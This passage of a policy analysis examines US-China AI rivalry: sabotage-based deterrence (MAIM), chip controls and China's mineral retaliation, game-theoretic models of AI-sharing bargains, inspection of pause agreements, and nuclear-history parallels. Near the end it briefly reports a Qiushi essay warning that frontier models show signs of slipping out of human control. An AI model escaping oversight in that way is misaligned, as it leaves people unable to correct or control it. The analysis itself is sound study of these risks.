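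American analysts have considered attacking too. In August 2026, CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* urged the government to study ways to keep China from being the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match people at a wide range of tasks. The options included military strikes on Chinese data centres before the system was finished. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called the idea "the height of recklessness". Data centres are already targets in other conflicts. Iran, for example, bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

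### Deterrence by sabotage

In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of attack to keep the peace. They predict that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn a lead into permanent dominance. Because every country knows this, they argue, none should dare to try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

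A country trying to stop a rival from gaining a lasting lead would start with spying and covert interference, move on to cyberattacks that ruin training runs, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say the clearest trigger would be AI research done without people, in which a huge number of AIs design their successors. They think sabotage is feasible because frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, and most laboratories have poor security.

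Critics raised several problems:

- **The trigger is vague.** In Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails partly because a nuclear attack is an unmistakable event. AI research becomes automated gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can work: American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack on the power grid would bring nuclear retaliation, and nobody has taken the grid down.
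- **There may be no time to react.** David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, tests the plan against the usual conditions for deterrence and finds that it fails them. He also argues that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts say months or years.
- **Sabotage may not deter.** Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND point out that a country that gives up its project loses the project, which is also what it would lose to sabotage. It might as well try.

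The last and most serious objection is that a country may still gain on average by trying for a lasting lead, even if sabotage would probably stop it. If success is worth 10 and the country has a 20% chance of escaping sabotage, trying is worth 2 on average, while giving up is worth nothing. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the country would also have to spend heavily on protecting the project. If protection cost 3, trying would be worth −1. The threat of sabotage therefore deters only if protection is expensive or sabotage almost always works.

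Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three steps. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The numbers are one analyst's guesses, but they suggest that sabotage is plausible and not inevitable.

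One reason Delaney gives for Chinese restraint is that China may expect to copy American advances quickly or steal the models. Chip controls weaken that expectation, since China might lack the chips to compete even with a stolen model. More successful controls therefore leave China fewer peaceful ways to catch up.

Under MAIM, very strong security could also look like preparation for a bid for dominance. This complicates precautions that most people would call responsible, such as Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run partly to protect the model's weights. Hendrycks and Khoja advise countries not to protect their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation, and Delaney lists weaker cybersecurity among the steps that someone who favours MAIM might take. But weak security helps criminals and makes the lead easier to steal.

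Other writers would avoid relying on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances between the great powers and more resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also focus on resilience and want the United States to be able to withstand whatever a rival's AI can do, whoever is ahead.

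### Taiwan

China claims Taiwan, where TSMC has its most advanced factories. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Some critics of chip controls argue that China has less to lose from such a war if the United States has already cut it off from the factories' best chips. A war would probably stop the factories. American companies would then lose their main supplier, while China would suffer less than if it had depended on those chips.

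The argument that chip controls make China more likely to attack Taiwan, by giving it less to lose, is logically sound, but the effect is probably small. China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the AI industry. A war would also expose China to sanctions, a possible blockade and perhaps a nuclear exchange with the United States, all of which matter far more than a supply of processors. Under the controls, Chinese companies can still buy many other chips from Taiwan, including ones for phones and cars. And in 2026 Beijing kept out most of the Taiwanese-made H200 AI chips that Washington was willing to sell, so it does not seem to value that supply enough for the risk of losing it to prevent a war.

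Destroying the factories would not quickly erase the American lead either. By Epoch AI's estimates, China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025, and the United States had roughly seven times as many. If American companies got no new chips, while Chinese output started at 390,000 a year and grew by 60% annually, as in the earlier example, China would still need more than six years to catch up. Capturing the factories intact would help China only briefly, because they need foreign parts and maintenance.

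The argument would be stronger if Chinese leaders came to believe that AI would soon decide the balance of power. Stopping the factories would then be a way to slow the United States, and the leaders might consider six years a short wait.

### How China has retaliated

China's best means of retaliation is its control of minerals. It refines most of the world's gallium and germanium, which manufacturers use in radar, fibre optics and some chips. It also dominates the processing of rare earths, metals that go into the strong magnets in cars and missiles.

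| Date | American or allied action | China's response |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Limits on chips and chipmaking machines | Announced licensing for gallium and germanium exports |
| December 3, 2024 | New controls on memory and chipmaking equipment the day before | Banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2025 | New tariffs | Required licences for seven rare earths and related magnets |
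| October 9, 2025 | Extension of the Entity List to subsidiaries of listed companies | Announced much wider rare earth controls, which also covered some foreign-made goods |
| June 22, 2026 | Additions to the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies | Put ten American firms on its export control list |

Only some of these measures were responses to chip controls, and the most damaging, the April 2025 licence requirement, was a response to tariffs. It held up magnet shipments around the world, and Ford had to stop production at a Chicago factory for a week in May. It also gave China the bargaining power to get American restrictions on chip design software lifted that July. In November 2025 the United States suspended the rule on subsidiaries for a year, and China did the same with its October controls and the ban on the three minerals.

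The June 2026 measures were milder. Kok (2026) reported them under the headline *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in ‘calibrated’ response*. China put ten firms on its export control list, including the rare earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. It also barred 46 American companies from government procurement, according to Seth (2026), in *US-China rare earth clash 2.0*. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* called the move largely symbolic for magnet exports, though it could delay American defence and mining projects and make them more expensive.

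China has been just as careful since the United States tightened the rules on remote access in November. Ten days before that rule took effect, the two countries extended their truce, and China extended its pause on the rare earth controls by two months (Fitzgerald, 2026, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*). It then also extended the pause on gallium, germanium and antimony. According to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), Beijing is waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the new chip rules, and Xi wants stable relations before a leadership congress in 2027. Short extensions let China keep the threat of reimposing the controls in case Xi changes his mind.

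Retaliation is therefore a drawback of denying China chips, and it has already won China concessions. But it has the same weakness as the chip controls, because each time China withholds a mineral, it gives the United States a stronger reason to develop other suppliers.

### Whether a large lead deters attack

Supporters of denial can reply that a rival is least likely to attack when it has little hope of winning. Fearon's model partly supports this. If the laggard's chance of winning is already 0.2 and will stay there, a war is worth 0.2 × 11 − 0.1 = 2.1 to it. The leader can offer a fifth of every prize, worth 2.2, and has no reason to break the deal later because its position is not changing. An established lead can therefore be stable. The danger arises while the leader is gaining a decisive advantage and the laggard can still stop it.

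It is hard to tell which situation the United States and China are in. The United States already has far more chips, and China has not attacked. But AI that speeds up its own development could keep shifting the balance, so the lead might never become stable. A large lead also does little to reassure countries with nothing to gain from the race. Hendrycks and Khoja think Russia, whose AI industry is weak, might prefer war if it lost hope of either stealing or disrupting the best models.

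The leading country could seem less threatening by showing that it would not use its lead to crush its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States might do this. It concludes that reassuring rivals would be hard if they were confident that America would gain a decisive advantage and want to exploit it. Reassurance is more promising if rivals are unsure, because it then only has to reduce their fear enough that war is not worth the risk.

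Delaney suggests building the promise into the technology. The United States could train its models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to build a successor without the same rule. He doubts that Washington would accept this constraint. China would also need some way to check that the rule was really in the models and that the United States had no models without it.

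## Whether rivals could make a sharing agreement hold

A country that promised to share its best AI could hand over last year's model and keep a better one secret. The other country would see only what it received. The receiving country could cheat too, by accepting the shared models while secretly continuing a project it had agreed to stop. Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory, where neither country has a separate best model to hide. A less ambitious bargain would allow the leader to keep its newest work to itself, which gives it less reason to lie.

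### A bargain that leaves the leader ahead

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a bargain between two states in which the leader shares some of its results and the laggard gives up its attempt to build the most powerful technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons.

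In the model, the gap is the number of discoveries by which the leader is ahead. Each period has four steps:

1. Each state decides whether to pay for research.
2. Research may produce a discovery. It may also cause an accident that harms both states.
3. A discovery that moves the frontier forward may turn out to be the decisive breakthrough, which Stafford and Trager call transformative AI. Nobody knows beforehand how far away it is. The state that reaches it gains a lasting benefit, the other suffers a lasting loss, and the race is over.
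4. If nobody has reached it, the leader can give the laggard some of its knowledge.

Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, the deal ends for good and both states race.

The leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first. The laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Accidents are also rarer, because only one state is trying out new technology and the other receives methods that have already worked.

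### Why the gap has to be the right size

One of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples shows when each side would keep the deal. A period's research costs 1 and has a 40% chance of producing a discovery. Each discovery is worth 0.9 a period. The leader gets all of that while it alone has the discovery, and half once the laggard has it too. Each state's research also causes accidents that reduce both states' payoffs by an average of 0.25 a period. One frontier discovery in ten is the breakthrough, from which the winner gains 1 a period and the loser loses 4. Both states value the next period at 95% of the present one, so receiving 1 in every period is worth 20.

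With these numbers, the laggard has a reason to do research however far behind it is. A discovery brings it 0.45 a period, worth 9 in total. A 40% chance of that, starting next period, is worth about 3.4 now, while research and its accidents reduce the laggard's payoff by 1.25.

When the leader has just made a discovery, it can also gain 9 by refusing to share an older one. But the race that follows brings more accidents and lets the laggard make discoveries by itself, and the leader might lose the breakthrough. The table shows how much better off each state is under these assumptions if it keeps the deal instead of starting a race.

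| Gap in discoveries | Leader's gain from keeping the deal | Laggard's gain from keeping the deal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | −4.1 | The laggard races |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | The deal holds |
| 3 | −0.5 | 5.8 | The leader stops sharing |
| 4 | −1.3 | 7.8 | The leader stops sharing |

When the gap is one, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up, and when it is three, the leader is safe enough to prefer keeping its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

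Surprisingly, high stakes help the deal hold. If the harm from losing the race were only 1 a period instead of 4, the laggard would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader would have so little to fear that it would never share. If the harm were 20, the deal would hold at gaps of four and five instead of two.

A middling gap isn't necessary when ordinary discoveries are worth little, because a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without any deal. If they are worth too much, no gap makes an agreement hold, because both states are always tempted to break it.

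Nobody knows how to convert a lead measured in months or chips into the model's units, so we can't use it to tell whether the gap between the United States and China is the right size for a deal. The model shows that a longer American lead could make a deal either easier or harder to reach.

China would also have to accept that the United States will reach the breakthrough first and that China will lose as a result. The laggard in the model accepts this because it would probably lose anyway. But the model leaves out war and sabotage, and it ends at the breakthrough, when the leader no longer needs the deal. This is Fearon's commitment problem again, and a Chinese government that expected to be dominated might attack or keep racing instead of accepting the deal.

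### Why payment can fail where sharing works

The leader could instead pay the laggard to stop its research. This seems simpler than sharing, and the leader keeps its technology to itself. But the gap between them then widens with every discovery the leader makes.

Suppose ordinary discoveries are worth so little that a laggard five discoveries behind would give up even without payment. The leader would stop paying once the gap reached five. The laggard expects this, so it starts racing at a gap of four, while it still has a chance. The leader then has no reason to pay at a gap of three, because the laggard is about to race anyway, and the same reasoning rules out each earlier payment, back to the first. A single large payment at the start fails too, because the laggard can take the money and still race.

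Sharing avoids this because the laggard stays the same distance behind. Its threat to resume racing doesn't weaken over time, so the leader still has a reason to keep its word. Stafford and Trager found that sharing has the greatest advantage over payment when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is a long way off. If discoveries are slow, payments may last long enough to satisfy the laggard, and in some cases only payment works.

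This is a problem for agreements in which members rent AI through the cloud. Renting protects the owner, who can cut off a country that breaks the rules. But a country that uses a model without learning how to build one falls further behind in knowledge, much like one that takes money, and the owner then has less to fear from cutting it off. China would therefore have good reason to insist on receiving the methods for building models.

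Deciding what counts as a fair share is also hard. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) argues that one developer can't simply pass knowledge to another, because knowledge consists of evidence and a way of interpreting it. A training method may be of little use to people who lack the experience to apply it. Stafford and Trager suggest one possible rule, which is that the leader hands over all its research up to a certain date. The choice of date would matter a great deal. Chinese models are now about six to eight months behind American ones, so if China stopped its own work and received American models with a one-year delay, it would be further behind than it is today.

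### Cheating in secret

Stafford and Trager also tested the bargain when one side cannot see what the other is doing. In one version, the laggard can do research in secret. It may then reach the breakthrough first, and it still receives the leader's results if its own research goes badly. But it has to pay for the research, can't openly use what it finds, and reveals its secret work if it causes an accident. Cheating isn't worth it if the breakthrough is far off or accidents do great harm.

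In the other version, the leader can hide its discoveries, so the laggard can't ask for one result per discovery. Instead, the leader shares one result at regular intervals. This agreement can also hold, but it can end if the leader makes no discoveries for a long time. The laggard may then catch up, and the leader will have nothing to share when the next transfer is due. The laggard can't tell whether the leader is unlucky or dishonest, so it resumes racing.

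Under some assumptions, a bargain can therefore survive even if one side is not monitored at all. Two of the draft's reasons for optimism look weaker than they did in 2022. One is that large-scale cheating would show up in hiring and purchases, but a laboratory whose AI does much of the research can expand a secret project by assigning it more of the laboratory's existing chips. The other is that a leader usually has to turn its discoveries into products to profit from them. But METR's evidence from Anthropic shows that a model can be very useful to a company's own researchers, which is a reason to keep a better one hidden.

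### What inspectors would have to check

*Plan A*, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, shows how much checking a serious agreement might need. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes its scenario, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, all training takes place in audited clusters, and researchers make their work transparent.

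New chips are the easiest to count, for example with a registry like Belfield's. Chips already in China are harder to count. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of smuggled chips differ by about 16 times the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger. With that much uncertainty, an inspector couldn't check China's declaration against trade records, though the problem would shrink as the old chips became obsolete.

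Satellite images allow a rough count of the chips in a large data centre, but they can't show whether the chips are serving customers, carrying out safety research or training a stronger model. To find out, inspectors would need access to the site or to reliable records from it.

If a training run took 49 days, as in Cunningham's estimate for Huawei's chips, an inspector who made one surprise visit a year would have a 13% chance of arriving during it. Inspectors would therefore need continuous records that the host could not alter. Tools for checking a developer's claims about a training run are still being researched, and Bucknall and colleagues consider them one of the safer subjects for rivals to research together.

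Undeclared sites are the hardest thing to find. Goldstein and Salib expect any serious secret competitor to be easy to spot, but better algorithms would let a smaller site do the same work, and inspectors can't count algorithms the way they count chips. A country could also rent chips abroad, so an agreement between two governments would need help from countries that host those chips, such as Malaysia.

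Current proposals could probably verify large new data centres fairly well if both governments let inspectors in. They would do worse with old chips and small secret sites.

Both governments would have security reasons to refuse. Gan cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Anyone planning sabotage could use a full list of data centres to choose targets. Inspectors might also learn how to steal the model weights.

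In the model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), a race is generally safer when states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. The exception is a highly decisive race, in which a small advantage in performance greatly raises the chance of winning. Such races are also usually more dangerous. Supporters of denial and supporters of joint development both tend to think the AI race is decisive, so they can't assume that more openness would make it safer.

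### How long inspection would keep working

Inspectors have to find a secret project while the other country still has time to respond. Suppose they have a 10% chance of finding it each month. They would then have a 72% chance of finding it within twelve months, but only a 47% chance within six. To have a 72% chance within six months, they would need a 19% chance each month, which would require much more intensive inspection.

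Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studied how this response time changes during a pause. In the main example, one country is six months behind the other when both agree to stop improving their models. If the trailing country cheats, it needs twelve months to catch up, because it makes most of its progress by copying the leader and has less to copy as it gets closer.

However, both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their compute every six months, so a secret project that starts later can go faster. By month 24, the trailing country could catch up in 5.74 months. Inspections must become more intensive to deter this, and eventually their burden outweighs the agreement's benefits.

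| Conditions in Gan's example | How long the agreement can last |
|---|---|
| Main case | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also carry out matching, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It fails from the start |

Plan A's pause would last 60 months, almost twice as long as the best of these cases. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the exact dates mean little. But any agreement that freezes models while chips keep accumulating would face the same problem. Limiting the growth of compute as well would give inspectors more time.

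Competitors might also slow down without sharing or paying for anything. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms in which the leader races to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety research or the other firm catches up. The follower never has to stop while it is behind, so nobody needs to check that it has stopped. But the leader gives up its lead by waiting, which the American government has so far been unwilling to do.

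### Whether denying chips helps or hurts a deal

Chip controls give the United States something to offer, as in O'Keefe's plan. *Sharing the AI Windfall* adds that sharing AI's benefits could help secure an American lead that leaves time for safety work. The United States and China already bargain with restrictions on chips and minerals, and both had eased some of theirs by their May 2026 summit in Beijing, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Limits on AI development could in principle become part of such a bargain.

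Withholding chips could also make an agreement easier to police. In Gan's example, a country that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of twelve, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A shortage of chips might also persuade China to accept a deal, like a laggard whose gap grows from one to two. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a laggard that is not very capable doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

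But a larger gap can make the leader lose interest in an agreement. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chip industry, and that keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Straits Times reported that in September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A leader confident of winning is likely to think this way, and the model predicts that it won't share.

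The controls may also push China towards hardware that outsiders can't monitor. Foreign suppliers have no records of the chips that Huawei makes, and companies with smuggled chips have good reason to hide them. If the United States sold China registered chips instead, it would at least know how many it had sold.

How serious this is depends mostly on whether China would admit inspectors. Advanced chip factories are large and few, so inspectors could count Huawei's chips where SMIC makes them. Controls on chipmaking machines make counting easier by limiting how many of these factories China can build, but controls on chips make it harder by creating a market for smuggled ones. An agreement might have to let companies declare smuggled chips without punishment, which Congress would find difficult to accept.

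The effect of denial on trust is harder to judge. The rule on remote access took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and they still reached an understanding on military AI. So denial has not prevented agreements that require little of either side. Letting foreign inspectors into data centres would require far more trust, and neither government has proposed it.

### What the two governments have agreed

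Trump and Xi agreed to the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the channel for serious AI incidents at their Washington summit in September 2026. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Analysts still considered the new working groups useful because they could help keep disputes from escalating.

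The announcements were brief. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments as saying the dialogue would "exchange views on risks and benefits". The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said both sides had agreed to use it, but the Chinese text used "AI". Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

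After the Shenzhen meeting in November, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. AsiaOne's report of his remarks doesn't mention the exchange of testing methods he had expected.

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work. Compliance would be very hard to verify, because a weapon that waits for a person's approval looks the same from outside as one that doesn't, and its owner can change the software in minutes. The understanding may still be useful, since both governments have their own reasons to avoid an accidental war.

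BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on AI safety. Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without defining it. On the same day, he rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). The guardrails are therefore unlikely to be binding rules.

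None of these agreements gives China an American model or training method, or requires either country to stop any research. If the dialogue leads to an exchange of testing methods, that would be the closest the two governments have come to sharing technology. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Concern about losing control of AI seems to be growing in China. In November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that the most advanced models were showing signs of slipping out of human control and that an intelligence explosion might endanger humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said no outlet with that much authority in China had used such strong language before. The essay doesn't commit the government to anything,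 and a country that is behind has other reasons to favour restraint. But fear of accidents affects whether a deal holds in Stafford and Trager's model. If the expected accident damage in the example above doubled from 0.25 to 0.5, the deal would hold at every gap of two or more, because even a leader far ahead would rather share than have its rival experiment.

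## What the nuclear record shows about denial and sharing

After 1945 the United States withheld nuclear technology from some countries, offered it to others, and in a few cases did both with the same country. Several proposals for AI borrow from these episodes, including O'Keefe's Chips for Peace. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so there are few cases to compare, and nobody can test how the Cold War would have gone under a different policy. But historians know how each episode ended, which nobody yet knows about the chip controls.

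### Withholding the bomb from an ally and an enemy

British scientists worked on the American bomb during the war, and in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to keep collaborating after it. Congress ended the collaboration with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, often called the McMahon Act, which made it a crime to give nuclear secrets to any foreign country. British ministers decided in January 1947 that Britain would build its own bomb, and it tested one in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In 1958 Congress changed the law to allow exchanges with allies that had already made substantial progress, and the two countries have cooperated on nuclear weapons ever since.

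The McMahon Act probably delayed Britain's bomb by some years. But several of the scientists who built the bomb had learned how at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, before the act was passed. The act also gave British ministers a reason to want their own bomb, because they could no longer count on American help. Congress resumed sharing only after Britain had shown it could build nuclear weapons without that help.

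The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, a little over four years after the first American test. American intelligence analysts had thought 1953 more likely. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had given Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of it. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI. In one of them, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from the Soviet spying that even a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos would leak its key ideas, so rival AI developers would stay close behind.

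American officials also tried to keep uranium from the Soviet Union. During the war they began buying up the richest ore abroad, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, expected the shortage to hold the Soviet Union back for many years. But the Soviet Union mined poorer ore in Central Asia and got more ore from East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The plan failed because a country willing to spend more could use worse ore. Huawei is trying something similar by connecting many weak chips to do the work of a few strong ones, though the computing power it produces is still a small fraction of Nvidia's.

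The American monopoly on the bomb lasted at least six times as long as China's current lag in AI models, but it brought the United States few concessions. During those years, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. This is evidence against the idea that talks with a rival go best when the United States is far ahead, although the American arsenal was still small and few Americans wanted another war.

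China's bomb is harder to interpret. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev promised China the help it needed to build a bomb, then stopped helping when the two countries fell out in the late 1950s. China carried on alone and tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967. Hecker thinks China would probably have done less well if it had kept relying on the Soviet Union.

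China's bomb program after Khrushchev cut off Soviet help is the closest nuclear parallel to Huang's claim that the chip controls sped up China's chip industry. But the Soviet Union had already helped set up an institute that worked on the bomb. By stopping halfway, Khrushchev left China with much of the knowledge and a strong reason to finish alone. Chinese AI developers are in a similar position because they had used Nvidia's chips and software for years before the controls began.

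### The controls that followed India's test

India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974 and called it peaceful. Canada had supplied the research reactor that produced the plutonium, and the United States had supplied the heavy water the reactor needed, both for peaceful use.

The main exporting countries responded by founding the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which calls for international inspection of what its members sell. In 1978 the United States went further and refused nuclear exports to any country that did not accept inspection of all its nuclear facilities. According to Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, the group did not adopt the same rule until 1992, eighteen years after the Indian test.

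Washington also pressed its allies to cancel particular sales. In the 1970s suppliers planned to sell Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan technology for making bomb material. Miller finds that in every case the United States at least partly stopped the exports or tightened the safeguards. South Korea and Taiwan later gave up their weapons programmes. Both relied on the United States for their defence, so Washington had much more influence over them than it has over China today.

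Pakistan kept trying, with a stronger motive after India's test, and took the technology from another supplier without its consent. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, describe how Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, copied centrifuge designs while working in the Netherlands for Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. He took the copies home and used his contacts in Europe to build the plant that made the material for Pakistan's first bomb. Later he sold old parts and blueprints to Iran and Libya. American pressure could stop a French or German company from selling a complete plant, but it was much less effective against Khan, who already had the designs and a list of parts suppliers.

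### How centrifuges escaped the controls

Uranium comes in two main forms, or isotopes, and a bomb needs a much higher share of the lighter one than natural ore contains. The wartime plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee separated them by forcing uranium gas through fine barriers. Each step improved the mixture by at most 0.4%, so the plant needed a huge number of steps. A gas centrifuge is a tube that spins so fast that the heavier gas collects near the wall. It typically improves the mixture by 20 to 50%, so even an early centrifuge plant needs only 30 to 40 steps.

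*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT, comparing the wartime Oak Ridge plant with a modern centrifuge plant. Oak Ridge employed about 12,000 people at its wartime peak, and by 1945 it used almost three times as much electricity as Detroit. A centrifuge plant able to make one bomb's worth of uranium a year would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator. It might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

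In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) used the history of twenty centrifuge programmes and once-secret British and American studies to conclude that nearly every country could now build basic centrifuges without foreign help or controlled materials. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges with very few people and resources. Kemp's explanation is that the technology needed for a bomb stayed the same for half a century while countries' own industries improved. He thinks the technical barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

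Centrifuge plants are also easy to hide. They use about as much power for their size as a building used for preparing food, and they leak so little gas that inspectors cannot detect them from more than a few kilometres away.

The presentation *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* gives reasons to think Kemp goes too far. It argues that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges alone and had to seek parts and help abroad, often illegally. If so, export controls could still have blocked some of what they needed. Iran received its first designs and components in 1987 but did not begin testing a complete set of 164 linked machines until April 2006. The delay had several causes, including secrecy and a pause for negotiations, but nineteen years is a long time if almost anyone can build centrifuges.

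In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp said that a country still has to know how to run a research programme, and that Libya and possibly Iraq did not. Controls can make such weaknesses worse. They are likely to work best on countries with poorly organised science, and China is not one of them.

A report in the Wilson Center's archive warned the American government that centrifuges could let 20 to 30 more countries make bomb material, but far fewer have built bombs. Kemp thinks most countries that could build them stopped because they had no urgent need and valued good relations with the United States. He would therefore put more effort into reducing the threats that make governments want the bomb. That advice is hard to apply to AI, because a country can want AI for better medicine, software or factories even if it doesn't feel threatened.

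Kemp's explanation of how the barrier fell is more useful for AI. Chip controls have one advantage over nuclear controls: a country that can make only five-year-old chips is still behind in AI, while one that can make old centrifuges can build a bomb. But the compute needed to reach any fixed level of AI ability keeps falling. If it falls fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, it falls about a thousandfold in five years. Chip controls might therefore keep China from having the best models for some time, but they are a poor way to permanently deny it any particular dangerous ability.

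### Two offers to the Soviet Union

Five weeks after Hiroshima, the American secretary of war, Henry Stimson, proposed bringing the Soviet Union into a partnership on atomic energy. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) suggested that the United States stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to do the same. The United States would lock away the bombs it had, and no country could use one unless all three governments consented. The three countries might also exchange what they learned about peaceful uses. His specific terms did not include sharing the bomb's design.

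In July Stimson had advised Truman to go slowly on any sharing until the Soviet Union became freer. By September he had concluded that demanding internal change would only cause resentment. He guessed that the Soviet Union would learn to make bombs in four to twenty years whatever Washington did, and he thought the exact date mattered less than its relations with the West when it got them. He accepted that an early offer might bring the date forward. But he thought it riskier to negotiate with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", because Soviet leaders would become more suspicious and work harder to build a bomb.

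*Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* also backed the plan after the cabinet discussed it on September 21. During the war, *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* had warned that secrecy might push the Soviet Union into a secret effort of its own and lead to a clash about twenty years later.

In November Truman instead agreed with Britain and Canada to take the matter to the United Nations, although Stimson had warned that the Soviet government would not take a proposal seriously if it came through a large international debate. Nobody can therefore say whether Stimson's offer would have worked. It may already have been too late, since Stalin had set up a crash programme under his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, three weeks before Stimson wrote. Stimson's forecast did prove right, as the Soviet bomb arrived at the very start of his range, while relations were terrible.

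The proposal that went to the United Nations began as a report by a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity company. The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 started from the fact that the same industry makes reactor fuel and bomb material. If countries ran that industry themselves, inspectors would have to guess what each plant was for. The committee wanted an international authority to own the uranium and run every dangerous stage of production. Any secret national plant would then break the rules, whatever its purpose, which would make the inspectors' work much simpler.

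The joint AI laboratory that Goldstein and Salib propose would likewise spare each country from having to judge what its rival intends to do with a separate model.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added punishments that no country, including the Soviet Union, could veto in the Security Council. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union proposed banning the bomb and destroying existing ones before setting up any control system. The United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks. In December a United Nations commission approved the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never carried out.

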